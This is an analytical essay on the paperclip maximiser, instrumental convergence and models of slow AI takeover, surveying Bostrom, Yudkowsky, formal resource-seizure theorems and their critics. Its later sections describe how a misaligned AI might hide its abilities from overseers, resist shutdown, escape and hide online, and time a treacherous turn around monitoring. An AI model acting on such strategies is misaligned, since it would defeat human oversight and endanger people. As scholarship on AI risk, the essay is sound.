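# The paperclip maximiser and competition for resources as models of slow AI takeover

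## The thought experiment and the terms it needs

The paperclip maximiser is an imagined superintelligent AI whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It uses up the Earth, including everything people need to live, because the Earth is raw material for paperclips, not because it is hostile to people. Philosophers and AI researchers have used the story since the early 2000s to explain how a machine could be extremely capable and still ruin everything humans care about. The story is also a common illustration of resource competition, the wider concern that AI systems and people will compete for the same matter, energy, land or income.

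People tend to remember that the paperclip maximiser turns the planet into paperclips, but forget to ask how long it took. An AI could in principle seize everything over a weekend, or it could spend decades buying up land and power stations before anyone died. Both would count as an AI takeover, and it is easy to apply an argument about one to the other without noticing.

### Bostrom's 2003 paper

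Most accounts of the story go back to *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. The paperclips take up two short passages in its six pages. Bostrom called the paper a "cartoonish sketch" of a few ideas.

His subject was superintelligence, which he defined as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, general wisdom and social skills included. This is a demanding definition. Deep Blue, the chess computer, fails it because it is good at only one thing. Corporations and the scientific community fail it too: they manage feats that no individual could, but they are too loosely joined to count as single intellects. (That exclusion matters for scenarios in which many AI-run firms push people aside and no one of them is a superintelligence.)

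Bostrom first mentions paperclips when arguing that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives. A superintelligence's top goal might be to serve humanity, or it might equally be something completely arbitrary, such as making paperclips. The superintelligence would then resist "with all its might" any attempt to change that goal.

A paperclip maximiser would resist a change to its goal because it would judge the change by the goal it already has. An optimiser is a system that chooses whatever actions it expects to score highest on its goal. If that goal is X, becoming a system that pursues Y would mean doing less for X, so it would reject the change. Later in the paper, Bostrom used this argument to reassure readers that a friendly superintelligence would stay friendly, but it works just as well for paperclips. He limited it to systems with a definite goal structure and one clearly identified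 top goal, which humans, with their competing drives, may not have. He thought this a good reason to build AI with an explicit top goal. The condition also means that the argument applies less clearly to systems that people train on data, where nobody has written down a top goal.

In the second passage, a well-meaning team of programmers causes the disaster by making a big mistake in designing the AI's goal system. The AI then starts turning all of the Earth, and then increasing portions of space, into paperclip factories. Nobody stops it, because Bostrom expected the first superintelligence to be unrivalled and able to kill its opponents, win them over or block whatever they tried. Two terms now describe this kind of dominance. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let one actor dominate the world against all opposition, and a singleton is a single decision-making power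 at the highest level with no rival able to check it.

In those few pages, Bostrom described two processes with very different speeds. He wrote that the step from roughly human-level AI to full superintelligence might take "days rather than years". He gave no dates for the conversion of the Earth and space, but the part in space would have to take a very long time because nothing travels faster than light.

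### Who thought of it first

The idea that an AI might kill people for their atoms is older than the paperclip example. In March 1999, a member of the Extropians mailing list, a forum for futurists, wrote that he could not see a runaway AI caring about anything as mundane as its supply of atoms, since it would soon move on to stranger technologies. Bostrom (1999), in *RE: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, asked why it wouldn't care. He wrote that if the AI were even slightly better off with our atoms than without them, everyone could end up dead unless people had taken care to make it ethical.

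Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, described an AI that people ask to solve a mathematical problem. It turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device and kills the person who asked. He blamed the designers for mistakenly making a subgoal the top goal. In a similar story, an AI converts all available mass into computer hardware to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem about prime numbers. Writers commonly credit that example to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, and treat it as the older of the two. The attribution is shaky, and the entry *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* on the wiki of the rationalist forum LessWrong, for example, gives the story without mentioning him.

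The earliest confirmed public mention of the paperclip example is a message that Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sent to the Extropians list on 11 March 2003. He referred in passing to a pure computational intelligence that does nothing except make paperclips, and did not present it as a new idea. Bostrom presented his paper at a conference in Baden-Baden between 28 July and 2 August of that year, and had it on his website by 5 August.

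So Yudkowsky used the example publicly about five months before Bostrom did. That doesn't settle who invented it, because academics write conference papers months before they present them, and Bostrom may well have had a draft by March. They also knew each other's work. Bostrom cites two of Yudkowsky's texts in the paper but doesn't credit anyone for the paperclip example.

The writer Sam Harris asked Yudkowsky on a podcast about the origin of the paperclip maximiser. Yudkowsky answered, "As far as I know, it's me," but added that it could still be Bostrom (transcript in MIRI's *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"*, 2018). In 2023 he offered 200 dollars for an earlier and fuller message that he remembered sending, but nobody seems to have produced it.

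One person has since searched the old archives with an AI model's help and reported no mention of paperclips before March 2003, either on the Extropians list or on SL4, a list that Yudkowsky founded. The same search wrongly dated the first SL4 discussion of the idea to June 2004. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Re: Ethics was In defense of physics*, was already arguing about paperclips there on 15 February. The search may have missed other messages too, so it is only weak evidence that nobody mentioned paperclips before March 2003. LessWrong's wiki entry, *Paperclip maximizer*, doesn't help much either, because its attribution has changed. It used to credit Bostrom, and the revision history shows that editors later credited conversations between Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and then Yudkowsky's message.

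### Two lessons from one story

Who proposed the thought experiment first matters because the two men meant different things by it. In both versions the AI is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend or that conflict with human interests, but the versions differ on how it became misaligned.

In Bostrom's version, people specify the wrong goal and the machine pursues it. His moral was that we should be careful what we wish for from a superintelligence, because we might get it. AI researchers now call specifying the wrong goal an outer alignment failure.

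Yudkowsky told Harris, in the MIRI transcript, that this is a distortion. He didn't think engineers at a company like Google would be foolish enough to give an AI paperclips as its goal. He worried instead that it is technically hard to get a particular goal into an AI and keep it there, so the AI ends up with a goal that is close to random. He described an AI with a "randomly rolled utility function" (a utility function is the score that an optimiser tries to raise) that happens to be highest when the universe is full of tiny molecular shapes like paperclips. The paperclips stand for anything that would be worthless even on the most generous and cosmopolitan view of what might have value. This is an inner alignment failure, in which people aim for one goal and the processes inside the AI settle on another. LessWrong's editors renamed their entry after "squiggles" to stop readers from picturing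 a factory that makes actual paperclips.

The surviving messages don't show that Yudkowsky meant this in 2003. The one from March 2003 doesn't explain where the goal came from. In February 2004 he wrote that anyone who wants something besides paperclips "should not build a paperclip optimization process", which sounds more like a warning about what people choose to build than about training going wrong. He gave his fuller explanation in 2018, some fifteen years after the event, but he may be remembering correctly, since his remark about a lost message fits that explanation.

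Better wording would help with a goal that people specified badly. Bostrom even suggested that designers could enlist the superintelligence itself to work out what they really meant by a request. That remedy is useless if the AI has an alien goal, because the AI could work out what its makers had meant and would still have no reason to act on it.

Popular retellings mostly follow Bostrom. In September 2026, several AI executives endorsed slowing development and the argument over human extinction intensified. *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), an Associated Press survey published by ABC News at the time, mentions the paperclip factories in its first sentence. It also includes a security researcher who dismissed such arguments as science fiction. A Wall Street Journal explainer from the same month, also published in the Hindustan Times as *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?*, describes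 a machine that somebody "told" to maximise paperclip production.

### The orthogonality thesis

Both versions assume that something very intelligent could want something very stupid. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. The word "orthogonality" comes from geometry, where a point can move along one of two perpendicular axes without moving along the other. Yudkowsky, who thinks Bostrom named the thesis, defends a strong form of it in the MIRI transcript. He argues that a mind of arbitrary power could pursue paperclips with no defect in its reasoning, and without being built in some odd way that keeps it from noticing how pointless they are.

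He asks us to suppose that a visitor from another dimension offers our civilisation a million dollars' worth of resources for every paperclip we make. We would get very good at making paperclips. We would still grow food, because starving people can't make paperclips, and we would fund research into better methods. If aliens attacked, we would fight them off to keep the factories running. None of that planning depends on why we want paperclips. A mind that valued paperclips for their own sake could plan in exactly the same way without the payment, so it could be as effective as a whole civilisation paid to make them.

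He also puts the point in terms of facts and values. How many paperclips a plan would lead to is a factual question, and so is which plan would lead to a very large number. A system that keeps working out which plan would do that, and acts on the answer, is a paperclip maximiser, and it never has to consider what it ought to do. It could know everything about goodness and still be a paperclip maximiser. Bostrom allowed for this in 2003, when he wrote that a superintelligence could easily surpass humans in moral thinking but still considered its initial goal to be of the utmost importance.

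Keith Henson raised an early objection on SL4, suggesting that a machine that thought about what paperclips are for might switch to making plastic ones, then report covers, and eventually magnetic storage. Yudkowsky asked in reply why any of that would matter to a mind that only wants paperclips. Henson's machine has the different goal of keeping documents together.

In the MIRI transcript, Harris reports a deeper doubt from the physicist David Deutsch, who thinks the AIs we build will be something like our descendants, with values that differ from ours but grow out of them. If this is supposed to be true by definition, Yudkowsky seems right to reply that refusing to call a machine intelligent won't stop it from dismantling planets. But Harris also gives a softer version, in which we would have to be very stupid to build such a machine and so almost certainly won't. This is a prediction about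 what engineers will do, and it can be true even if the orthogonality thesis is also true.

The economist Bryan Caplan (2016), replying to a list of premises from Yudkowsky, readily agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" but found the rest of the wording too full of jargon to judge. The premise he accepted is enough to make a paperclip maximiser possible, but not to make one likely. Yudkowsky objects a little to the word "orthogonality", because making a human smarter might well change what that human values, but he counts the maximiser as a different sort of agent. The orthogonality thesis doesn't settle which sort a system trained on human writing would be, because that depends on the training.

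A pointless goal alone does not explain why people would get hurt, so the thought experiment also relies on instrumental convergence. This is the claim that very different final goals favour the same intermediate aims, such as survival and acquiring resources.

### How fast ability rises, control passes and people die

"Slow takeover" can mean several things, because three processes are involved and each has its own pace.

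Takeoff is the rise of AI from roughly human ability to far above it. Bostrom's "days rather than years" refers only to takeoff. The usual explanation for a fast takeoff is that an AI improves its own design, which makes it better at making further improvements, and so on. Yudkowsky said in 2018 that he put less weight on this than he would have ten years earlier. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, had become superhuman at its games without deeply redesigning itself, and he now thought an AI might become dangerous with much less self-improvement than he had assumed.

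In a takeover, the most consequential decisions pass from people to AI systems whose goals are bad by human standards. A slow takeover happens over months, years or decades, whether or not any system plans it. A sudden loss of control is an abrupt event after which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. The pace of takeover need not match the pace of takeoff. LessWrong's entry includes a variant with no intelligence explosion, in which society spends years handing over more and more of its work to machines. A system barely above the threshold of general intelligence then takes over the rest, possibly quickly, with some fairly narrow trick.

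In the paperclip story, the pace at which people die, if they do, depends on how fast the machine uses up whatever keeps them alive, and the deaths could begin long after humans have lost control. According to the Hindustan Times explainer, the AI systems in *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, marginalise people first and exterminate them later. The explainer also describes a future in which nobody kills humans, but they gradually cede control until they can no longer steer or even understand what happens to them. That could still be an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk covers both.

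In AI safety, "control" usually refers to the measures people use to keep an AI in check. A controlled takeover or controlled extinction would be the opposite, a process in which the AI sets the order and pace and people have no say. "Controlled extinction" isn't an established term, and it suggests that the extinction is intended. The paperclip maximiser directs what happens, but it intends only to make paperclips, and the deaths are a side effect it has no reason to avoid. In gradual disempowerment, by contrast, people lose influence as AI replaces them in the economy, the state and culture, without a coup and possibly without anyone directing the process.

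## Why an open-ended goal leads to taking resources

A paperclip maximiser's goal doesn't include land, power stations or sunlight. The usual explanation for why it would still take them from people is that with more resources it could do more of almost anything. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version of this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), and Bostrom later turned it into the thesis of instrumental convergence.

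### The argument in words

In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a conference talk, Omohundro (2009) predicted that a carelessly designed chess robot would resist being switched off, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources. He expected the same of any sufficiently powerful optimiser, however it was built. The robot can't play chess once it is switched off, so it has a reason to stay on. It also has a reason to acquire more space, time, free energy and matter, because these help with nearly every goal. Its goal doesn't refer to anyone, so it has no reason to care whom it hurts in the process.

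Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare resources to fuel in *Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Drivers have different destinations, but nearly all of them have to stop for petrol.

Omohundro uses an argument from economics to explain why a machine would pursue its goal single-mindedly. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could waste money travelling in circles for ever. He thinks a self-improving system would look for weaknesses like this in itself and remove them, until it behaved as if it were maximising expected utility (the average score of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities). Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, is less convinced by arguments of this type. An agent with inconsistent beliefs about probabilities can lose money to a clever bookmaker,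 but if it never meets one, correcting those beliefs may not be worth the effort. Omohundro himself claimed only that his "drives" are tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them.

Bostrom listed five aims that would improve an agent's chances of achieving its goals, across a wide range of goals and situations: staying in existence, keeping its present goals, becoming smarter, improving its technology and acquiring resources. He concluded that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them.

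Bostrom argues that a superintelligence would have reason to acquire far more resources than it needs to run its own mind. People who accumulate wealth far beyond their needs often do so for status, or to attract friends and mates, and a machine might have no such social motives. But with mature technology, matter and energy can serve almost any purpose, and a superintelligence could always use more of them to think faster, build backups or strengthen its defences. Acquiring them would also become easier. Once it could build a self-replicating space probe, it could colonise much of the observable universe by launching just one, so even resources of little value would be worth collecting. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use resources from the rest of the universe to build computers that work out how best to arrange the planet.

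Impatience wouldn't stop the expansion either. Suppose an agent discounts future gains and losses by a fixed percentage per year. If a probe would launch a hundred million years from now, the resources it could gather soon afterwards and the resources used to launch it are both worth almost nothing to the agent today. The discount shrinks both by about the same factor, so the launch can still be worthwhile.

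Bostrom limits his claim more than popular versions do. He predicts unlimited acquisition for a superintelligent singleton, which has no serious rivals. An agent that can't easily gather resources, or turn them into something useful, may find that gathering them isn't worthwhile. Rivals may already hold what it wants. If it isn't sure whether it has powerful rivals, it faces strategic questions that Bostrom admits we don't fully understand. So the argument is strongest once a system has won, and weaker for the years in which a slow takeover would be under way. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, similarly argued that AIs that could plausibly but not confidently threaten humanity have less reason to start a conflict when they could cooperate, because they are less likely to win it.

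### A world divided into regions

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) model the argument mathematically. They admit that the theorems will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious, but the model is still useful because it makes the assumptions explicit.

In this model, the world has n regions. At each step the agent chooses an action for every region, and the region's next state depends only on its present state and that action. The agent has a stock of resources, which it divides among the regions. The actions available in a region depend on the resources the agent allocates there, and those actions can use up resources or produce new ones. The regions affect one another only through this shared stock. A resource can be energy, matter, or a technology for converting one thing into another.

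If sᵢ is the state of region i, the agent's utility is the sum of its utilities for the separate regions:

U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

U depends only on the final state. The agent considers every sequence of actions that its resources allow and picks one that makes U as large as possible. It is indifferent to region i if Uᵢ stays the same whatever happens there.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan for a region a "cheap lunch" if it eventually gives back any resources it needs to get started and produces new ones as well. Their example is solar panels, which eventually return the energy used to make them. Suppose an agent is indifferent to a region, but a cheap lunch there would supply the resources for a plan in the other regions. If that plan is worth more than anything the agent could achieve in those regions without the extra resources, and it can spare what the cheap lunch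 needs to start, then every optimal strategy takes resources from the region. If the extra resources wouldn't improve anything elsewhere, Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove only that some optimal strategy takes them.

The result extends to an agent that does care about the region. Let Δu be the gap between the agent's scores for the best and worst possible outcomes there. Every optimal strategy still takes resources from the region if the plan those resources make possible is worth more than u + Δu.

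These theorems guarantee only that the agent takes something, which could be very little. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also describe a toy world in which it takes nearly everything from a region. Each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which gives it one unit of energy and leaves a permanent X. It can also spend a unit to turn a 0 into a 1. Its score is the number of 1s, weighted by region. Suppose people live in a region to which the agent gives no weight, and the other regions together start with at least as many 0s as that region has bits. Every optimal strategy then burns all of that region's bits, or all but one.

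Giving the region some weight in the agent's goal doesn't protect the people in it. The agent still turns the bits there into 1s or burns them, leaving at most one 0. It cares only about having 1s in the region, and the people may have wanted something else.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent holds 10 units of resources and can make 1,000 paperclips from each. It could strip a region where people live, which would use up 2 units and yield 5. That would leave it with 13 units, enough for 13,000 clips, compared with 10,000 if it spares the region. The agent therefore prefers to spare the region only if doing so is worth more than 3,000 clips under its goal. The calculation doesn't include the region's value to the people who live there.

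The physicist Frank Tipler has argued that resources are so abundant that powerful machines will leave us alone. But even if the agent held a million units instead of 10, stripping the region would still bring in another 3,000 clips. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply in the same way that, however much energy there is elsewhere, the agent would leave the Earth's alone only if taking it used more energy than it yielded. They estimate that a square metre of land receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day and carries about 10⁸ joules of chemical energy in living matter. On those figures, ten days of sunlight provide as much energy as all the living matter there, so the agent would gain more from the land than from the organisms on it.

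People might change the agent's decision by defending the region or offering a trade. If they could defend it well enough that the agent had to use 6 units to take it instead of 2, the agent would lose by attacking. If they could offer it 4 units to stay away, it would do better to accept, since stripping the region brings in only 3. Mark Waser and J. Storrs Hall, two AI researchers, have argued that powerful machines would behave ethically because they would benefit from cooperation and trade. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that their agent would trade with people, but only as long as it couldn't get more by force.

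If a failed attempt would leave the agent with nothing, it should try only if its chance of success is above 10/13, or about 77 per cent. Below that, it does better to leave the region alone for now, as Shulman's argument suggests, and look for ways to improve its chances. The model doesn't favour a quick seizure over a slow one. Only the final state counts, so a plan that strips the region on the first day and one that strips it after a century can both be optimal.

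The model also assumes that the agent can find the best of all possible plans. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that this would take something close to omniscience, and that real systems have to rely on shortcuts. But they argue that a powerful system which roughly maximises utility would very probably strip the same regions if it could work out how. The model also places the agent outside the world it acts on, which makes self-preservation awkward to represent, and includes other agents only as part of what the agent has to predict.

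### Goals with a limit

Bostrom doubts that asking for a fixed number of paperclips, instead of as many as possible, would be enough to stop an agent from taking more resources. He imagines an agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use extra resources to check the count and whether each one meets the specification, then check again, and so on. Each check is worth less than the one before, but an agent that maximises expected utility will carry on as long as it has nothing better to do and loses nothing it cares about by checking.

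Suppose that success is worth 1 and failure 0, that the agent is 99 per cent sure of its count, and that each check removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt. The first check raises its expected score by 0.009, the next by 0.0009, and the gains never reach zero. But if the goal also subtracted 0.001 for every check, the agent would make one and then stop.

A limited goal can restrain an agent if using more resources makes its score worse. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow describes an AI that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or inventing new technology would delay the delivery. The LessWrong Wiki entry *Basic AI drives* gives a more direct example, an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible.

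Another approach is to limit how hard the agent tries. In 1956 Herbert Simon proposed agents that "satisfice", accepting any plan whose expected score passes a threshold. If the threshold in my illustration were 99 per cent, a satisficer could stop as soon as it had made the clips.

A satisficing goal, which only requires the agent to reach a threshold, removes the pressure to take more resources. But it doesn't rule out an extreme plan, since turning a whole continent into checking equipment would also pass the threshold. Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out that building a powerful agent to do the job is a sure way to satisfice, and that second agent might be a maximiser. A satisficing goal would therefore limit resource use if the agent could reach its threshold with what it already had and something else, such as a penalty for resources used by the agent or its helpers, led it to choose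 a modest plan.

### What Turner and colleagues proved

Benson-Tilsen and Soares start from a given goal. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and four colleagues tried to show that seeking power tends to be optimal for most goals. Thorstad sets out their theorems before criticising them in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026).

Their agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward R(s) in each state s. It discounts later rewards by a factor γ, which is at least 0 and below 1. An optimal policy is a way of choosing actions that makes the discounted total as large as possible, and V*(s) is that total for an agent starting in s. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as

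Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

where E is the average over the reward functions that the agent might have. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for where the agent already is, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. Power in this sense is the ability to do well later, whatever the goal turns out to be.

The paper then compares the options that different states offer. Its first theorem says that state A has at least as much power as state B for most reward functions if, once we relabel the states, everything the agent could do from B has a counterpart among the things it could do from A. The second theorem covers the case where one action leads to a part of the world that contains a copy of what another action leads to, and the agent can't reach either part in any other way. The first action is then at least as likely to be optimal for most reward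 functions.

Turner and colleagues define "most" by shuffling the rewards among the states and counting how many arrangements favour each option. For example, suppose an agent must settle permanently in one of four states, one of which is shutdown, and all four take equally long to reach. If the four rewards are all different, there are 24 ways to assign them, and shutdown gets the highest reward in 6. In the other 18, an optimal agent avoids shutdown.

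Turner and colleagues conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. They say this is an extrapolation, and the results above do not yet include a theorem about taking resources from people.

### Gallow's objection

Gallow thinks that the instrumental convergence thesis doesn't distinguish what would be useful to have from what it is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because it would take time and he might fail. Pursuing resources would have downsides for a superintelligence too. We can't assume that they would be small, since a downside is just something the agent doesn't want, and by the orthogonality thesis we don't know what it wants.

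To test the thesis, he imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. Every complete way the world could turn out has the same expected value for her, and how much she likes one outcome is independent of how much she likes another. Under these assumptions, Sia is as likely to prefer one action as any other, even if one of them is seizing the world's power stations.

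With more than two options, some biases do appear. Sia leans towards actions that leave less to chance, given a slightly stronger assumption about the random draw. In many decisions she also leans towards keeping her present desires, and she favours choices that allow more choices later. For example, if she can take one prize today or wait and choose from four others, and each of the five is equally likely to be her favourite, she has an 80 per cent chance of waiting. But Gallow denies that this amounts to a bias towards survival or resources. Sia might play Russian roulette if surviving led to many more decisions and the safe option led to none. He concludes that these biases at best weakly support Bostrom's view that catastrophe is the default outcome.

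One reply is that Gallow's random desires lack the pattern that makes resources useful. How much Sia likes a world with 13,000 paperclips is unrelated to how much she likes one with 10,000. Anything we would recognise as a goal has more pattern than that. If more clips are always better, extra resources help, and the result of Benson-Tilsen and Soares applies. This reply seems right to me for paperclip maximisers.

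Gallow can answer that this reply concedes his main point, because the argument now depends on which goals AI systems will actually have, and we can't infer that from the orthogonality thesis. He calls for empirical work on that question. Companies build systems to increase things such as revenue or test scores, so "more is better" goals are plausible, but training may also give such a system other goals that restrain it.

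Gallow also allows Sia to care about what she does, not only about how things end up. If she wants to calculate digits of pi, she might prefer not to stop calculating to find a use for anyone's atoms. Benson-Tilsen and Soares exclude this possibility by scoring only the final state. Stopping to gather resources helps an agent that wants as many digits as possible in the end, because it can calculate more later, but it interrupts the very activity that an agent who simply wants to keep calculating cares about.

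Even the bias towards keeping one's desires is in dispute. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, which Helena Ward and Jen Semler co-wrote, argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. The usual reply is that an agent judges any change to its goal by the goal it has at the time. The dispute matters more for a slow takeover than for a fast one, because the goals of an agent that needs decades to gather resources could drift in that time.

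### Thorstad's objection

Thorstad agrees that power would be useful for many goals, but he objects that the case for catastrophe needs a much stronger claim: that many intelligent agents would seek so much power that getting it would permanently disempower humanity. He finds money useful, for example, but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An AI that slightly overvalued situations in which people drink green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries. A state can seek power without wanting to destroy its competitors, perhaps because it gives at least some weight to the welfare of people abroad.

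One reply uses the theorem about agents that care a little. A modest concern for people protects them only while it outweighs the gain from ignoring it, and that gain grows as technology improves. In the paperclip example, an agent that valued the region at 5,000 clips would spare it. If better factories later let the agent make a million clips from each unit, stripping the region would yield 3 million clips, and the same agent would take it. But this assumes that a large enough gain can always outweigh concern for people. Thorstad's refusal to rob a bank doesn't seem to depend on how much is in the vault, and an AI with similar scruples would not fit the model.

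Thorstad also doubts that training would produce an AI with so little concern for people. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research if it were a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It answered that it would not and gave sensible moral reasons. Researchers have trained simple agents that learned the wrong goal, such as one that collected keys when it should have been opening chests, but Thorstad expects this to happen less as systems train on a wider range of situations. The conversation with GPT-4o is weak evidence, because a system can predict what people would object to and still do it. Better evidence would come from tests in which a model has something to gain by misbehaving.

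His criticism of the Turner theorems is more convincing. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, in which it might count sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of everything else the agent could do, and by the second theorem most reward functions favour going in. So either we can make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland, or a sensible agent would treat all those states as much the same, in which case counting states is not a good guide to what an agent would do.

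Thorstad adds that shuffling an agent's rewards doesn't show what it could easily have wanted. He could help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and he would rather help. Most ways of shuffling his values among those four outcomes would make him a criminal, but that doesn't mean he narrowly escaped becoming one, because his upbringing didn't pick his values at random. Training doesn't pick an AI's values at random either. A defender of the theorems could answer that training is imperfect and that many different goals might produce the same good behaviour during it. That may be true, but the theorems don't model training.

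## How one system could take control slowly, and what could stop it

Even if training produced a system with an open-ended goal, it would start out on its owners' computers, using electricity that other people generate, and its owners could switch it off. An agent has the strongest reason to take resources when it has already beaten everyone else. An account of slow takeover therefore has to explain how a system could become that strong before anyone stopped it.

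### From secrecy to open action

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gives the best-known answer, dividing a takeover by a single system into four phases. In the first, people do the research, and the system depends on them for every improvement. The second begins when the system becomes better at designing AI than they are and starts to improve itself. In the third, covert preparation, it makes a long-term plan and hides its abilities and aims, because its makers would interfere if they knew. In the fourth, it is strong enough to act openly. It might kill people in a deliberate strike because they could resist. If it had nothing to fear from them, they might die as a side effect of its building projects.

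Bostrom called the switch from good behaviour to open hostility the "treacherous turn". A weak AI behaves well because its makers would otherwise shut it down or change it, and it stops once they no longer can. Its goal may have been the same all along, so a good record is poor evidence of good intentions. Suppose overseers think there is a 10 per cent chance that a system is misaligned. If a misaligned system has a 90 per cent chance of behaving well throughout testing, and an aligned one is certain to, a clean record should lower their estimate only to about 9 per cent.

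The phases come in a fixed order, but their length can vary, and covert preparation could take an afternoon or thirty years. Turchin and Denkenberger look more closely at this middle period in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*. They distinguish a "young" AI, which is more capable than most humans but not yet superintelligent, from a "mature" one that has already taken over. In their baseline timeline, the young AI turns against its creators while they still have it confined, then escapes and hides on the internet until it is strong enough to take over. Bostrom's system instead waits until it is strong before turning against its creators. Turchin and Denkenberger also discuss a late turn, which they say has clear advantages for the AI.

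### Young systems and mature ones

A young AI is under time pressure, because its owners may switch it off and a rival AI may overtake it. Turchin and Denkenberger expect it to pursue survival and power first and its final goal later. They conclude that a paperclip maximiser and a benevolent AI would behave almost identically at this stage. The maximiser would make hardly any paperclips yet. The benevolent AI might choose a less harmful way of gaining power, but only if this didn't endanger its eventual success.

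That last condition assumes that a benevolent AI cares about reaching a good outcome and will use whatever means it needs. An AI that thought it wrong to deceive its owners, or that wanted them to be able to switch it off, would behave differently from the start. Most people would expect something like this from a benevolent AI. So the claim holds for maximisers with good goals but is doubtful for good systems in general. Overseers would still have a problem, because a misaligned system could imitate whatever good behaviour they were looking for.

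Time pressure also affects how violent the takeover would be. Turchin and Denkenberger think a young AI would choose simple and brutal methods because it would lack the time and ability to find better ones. It might cause a global catastrophe to stop other teams from finishing their own AIs. An AI with more advanced technology could probably take over without killing anyone, although people might still die afterwards.

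An escaped AI also has to spend effort hiding. People would search for it and might shut down the internet or the electricity supply to stop it. Its owners would probably still have its source code, so they could hunt it down with a copy that might be just as capable. An AI that cooperates with its owners avoids these problems, and they keep supplying it with computers and power. Turchin and Denkenberger therefore expect a cooperating AI to have a better chance of a fast takeoff. It could wait to turn against people until it was fully superintelligent and had a large infrastructure of its own.

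### Reasons to wait

Cooperating with people would also keep the system working, because a data centre needs electricity, repairs and new chips, all of which come from industries that people run. If the system killed everyone before machines could operate those industries, it would soon stop working. How soon it could manage without people therefore depends on robots and factories as well as on its intelligence.

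An agent that wants to turn as many galaxies as possible into paperclips would lose very little by waiting. The expansion of the universe carries galaxies permanently out of reach, so the agent loses some raw material every year. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, puts the relative loss at about one part in five billion a year. He was discussing humanity's future, and concluded that we have little reason to rush, but the same arithmetic applies to a paperclip maximiser.

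The figure is easy to check. Something that leaves today at the speed of light can eventually reach places up to a distance of

R = ∫ dt / a(t)

where the integral runs from now into the infinite future and a(t) is the scale of the universe relative to today. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) gives R as about 16.6 billion light years. Since a is 1 at present, leaving a year later reduces R by one light year. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so the share lost is three times one part in 16.6 billion, or about one part in 5.5 billion, which agrees well with Ord's figure.

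At that rate, waiting a century would lose the agent about one part in 55 million, so the wait would be worthwhile if it raised the agent's chance of success by one in ten million.

The argument for waiting only works if the agent values late paperclips as much as early ones. An agent that discounts the future by 1 per cent a year loses 1 per cent of the value of its plans by starting a year late, which is about 55 million times what it loses to the expansion of the universe. Bostrom showed that such an agent might still want to colonise space eventually, but it would have a reason to start soon. An AI whose goal concerned only the Earth wouldn't care about the galaxies, and its patience would depend on what it expected to gain or lose here.

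### Reasons to hurry

The main risk of waiting is that somebody might stop the system first. To estimate the threat from rivals, Turchin and Denkenberger assume that about 100 teams are trying to build general AI, that all of them will succeed within two years of each other, and that their successes are evenly spread over that time. A new system would then appear about every seven days. They think a week may be too short for the first system to gain a decisive advantage, because a self-improving AI has to test each new version of itself. Several systems might then take off at once. The gap could shrink to hours if the first launch provoked other teams to start their systems before they were ready.

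The seven-day figure follows directly from rough assumptions. The count of 100 is an order-of-magnitude estimate based on the field in about 2017. In the same passage, Turchin and Denkenberger say there are about ten main players, and if only those matter, the average gap is 73 days. Even spacing is also doubtful, and a leader needs to know its own lead over the next team, which may be very different from the typical gap between teams.

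Suppose a system would have a 50 per cent chance of success if it tried to take control now and a 90 per cent chance in a year. It does better to wait if it thinks the chance that its owners or a rival will stop it in the meantime is below 4/9, or about 44 per cent. Better monitoring raises that chance, so it could push a misaligned system into acting early, when people have the best chance of defeating it.

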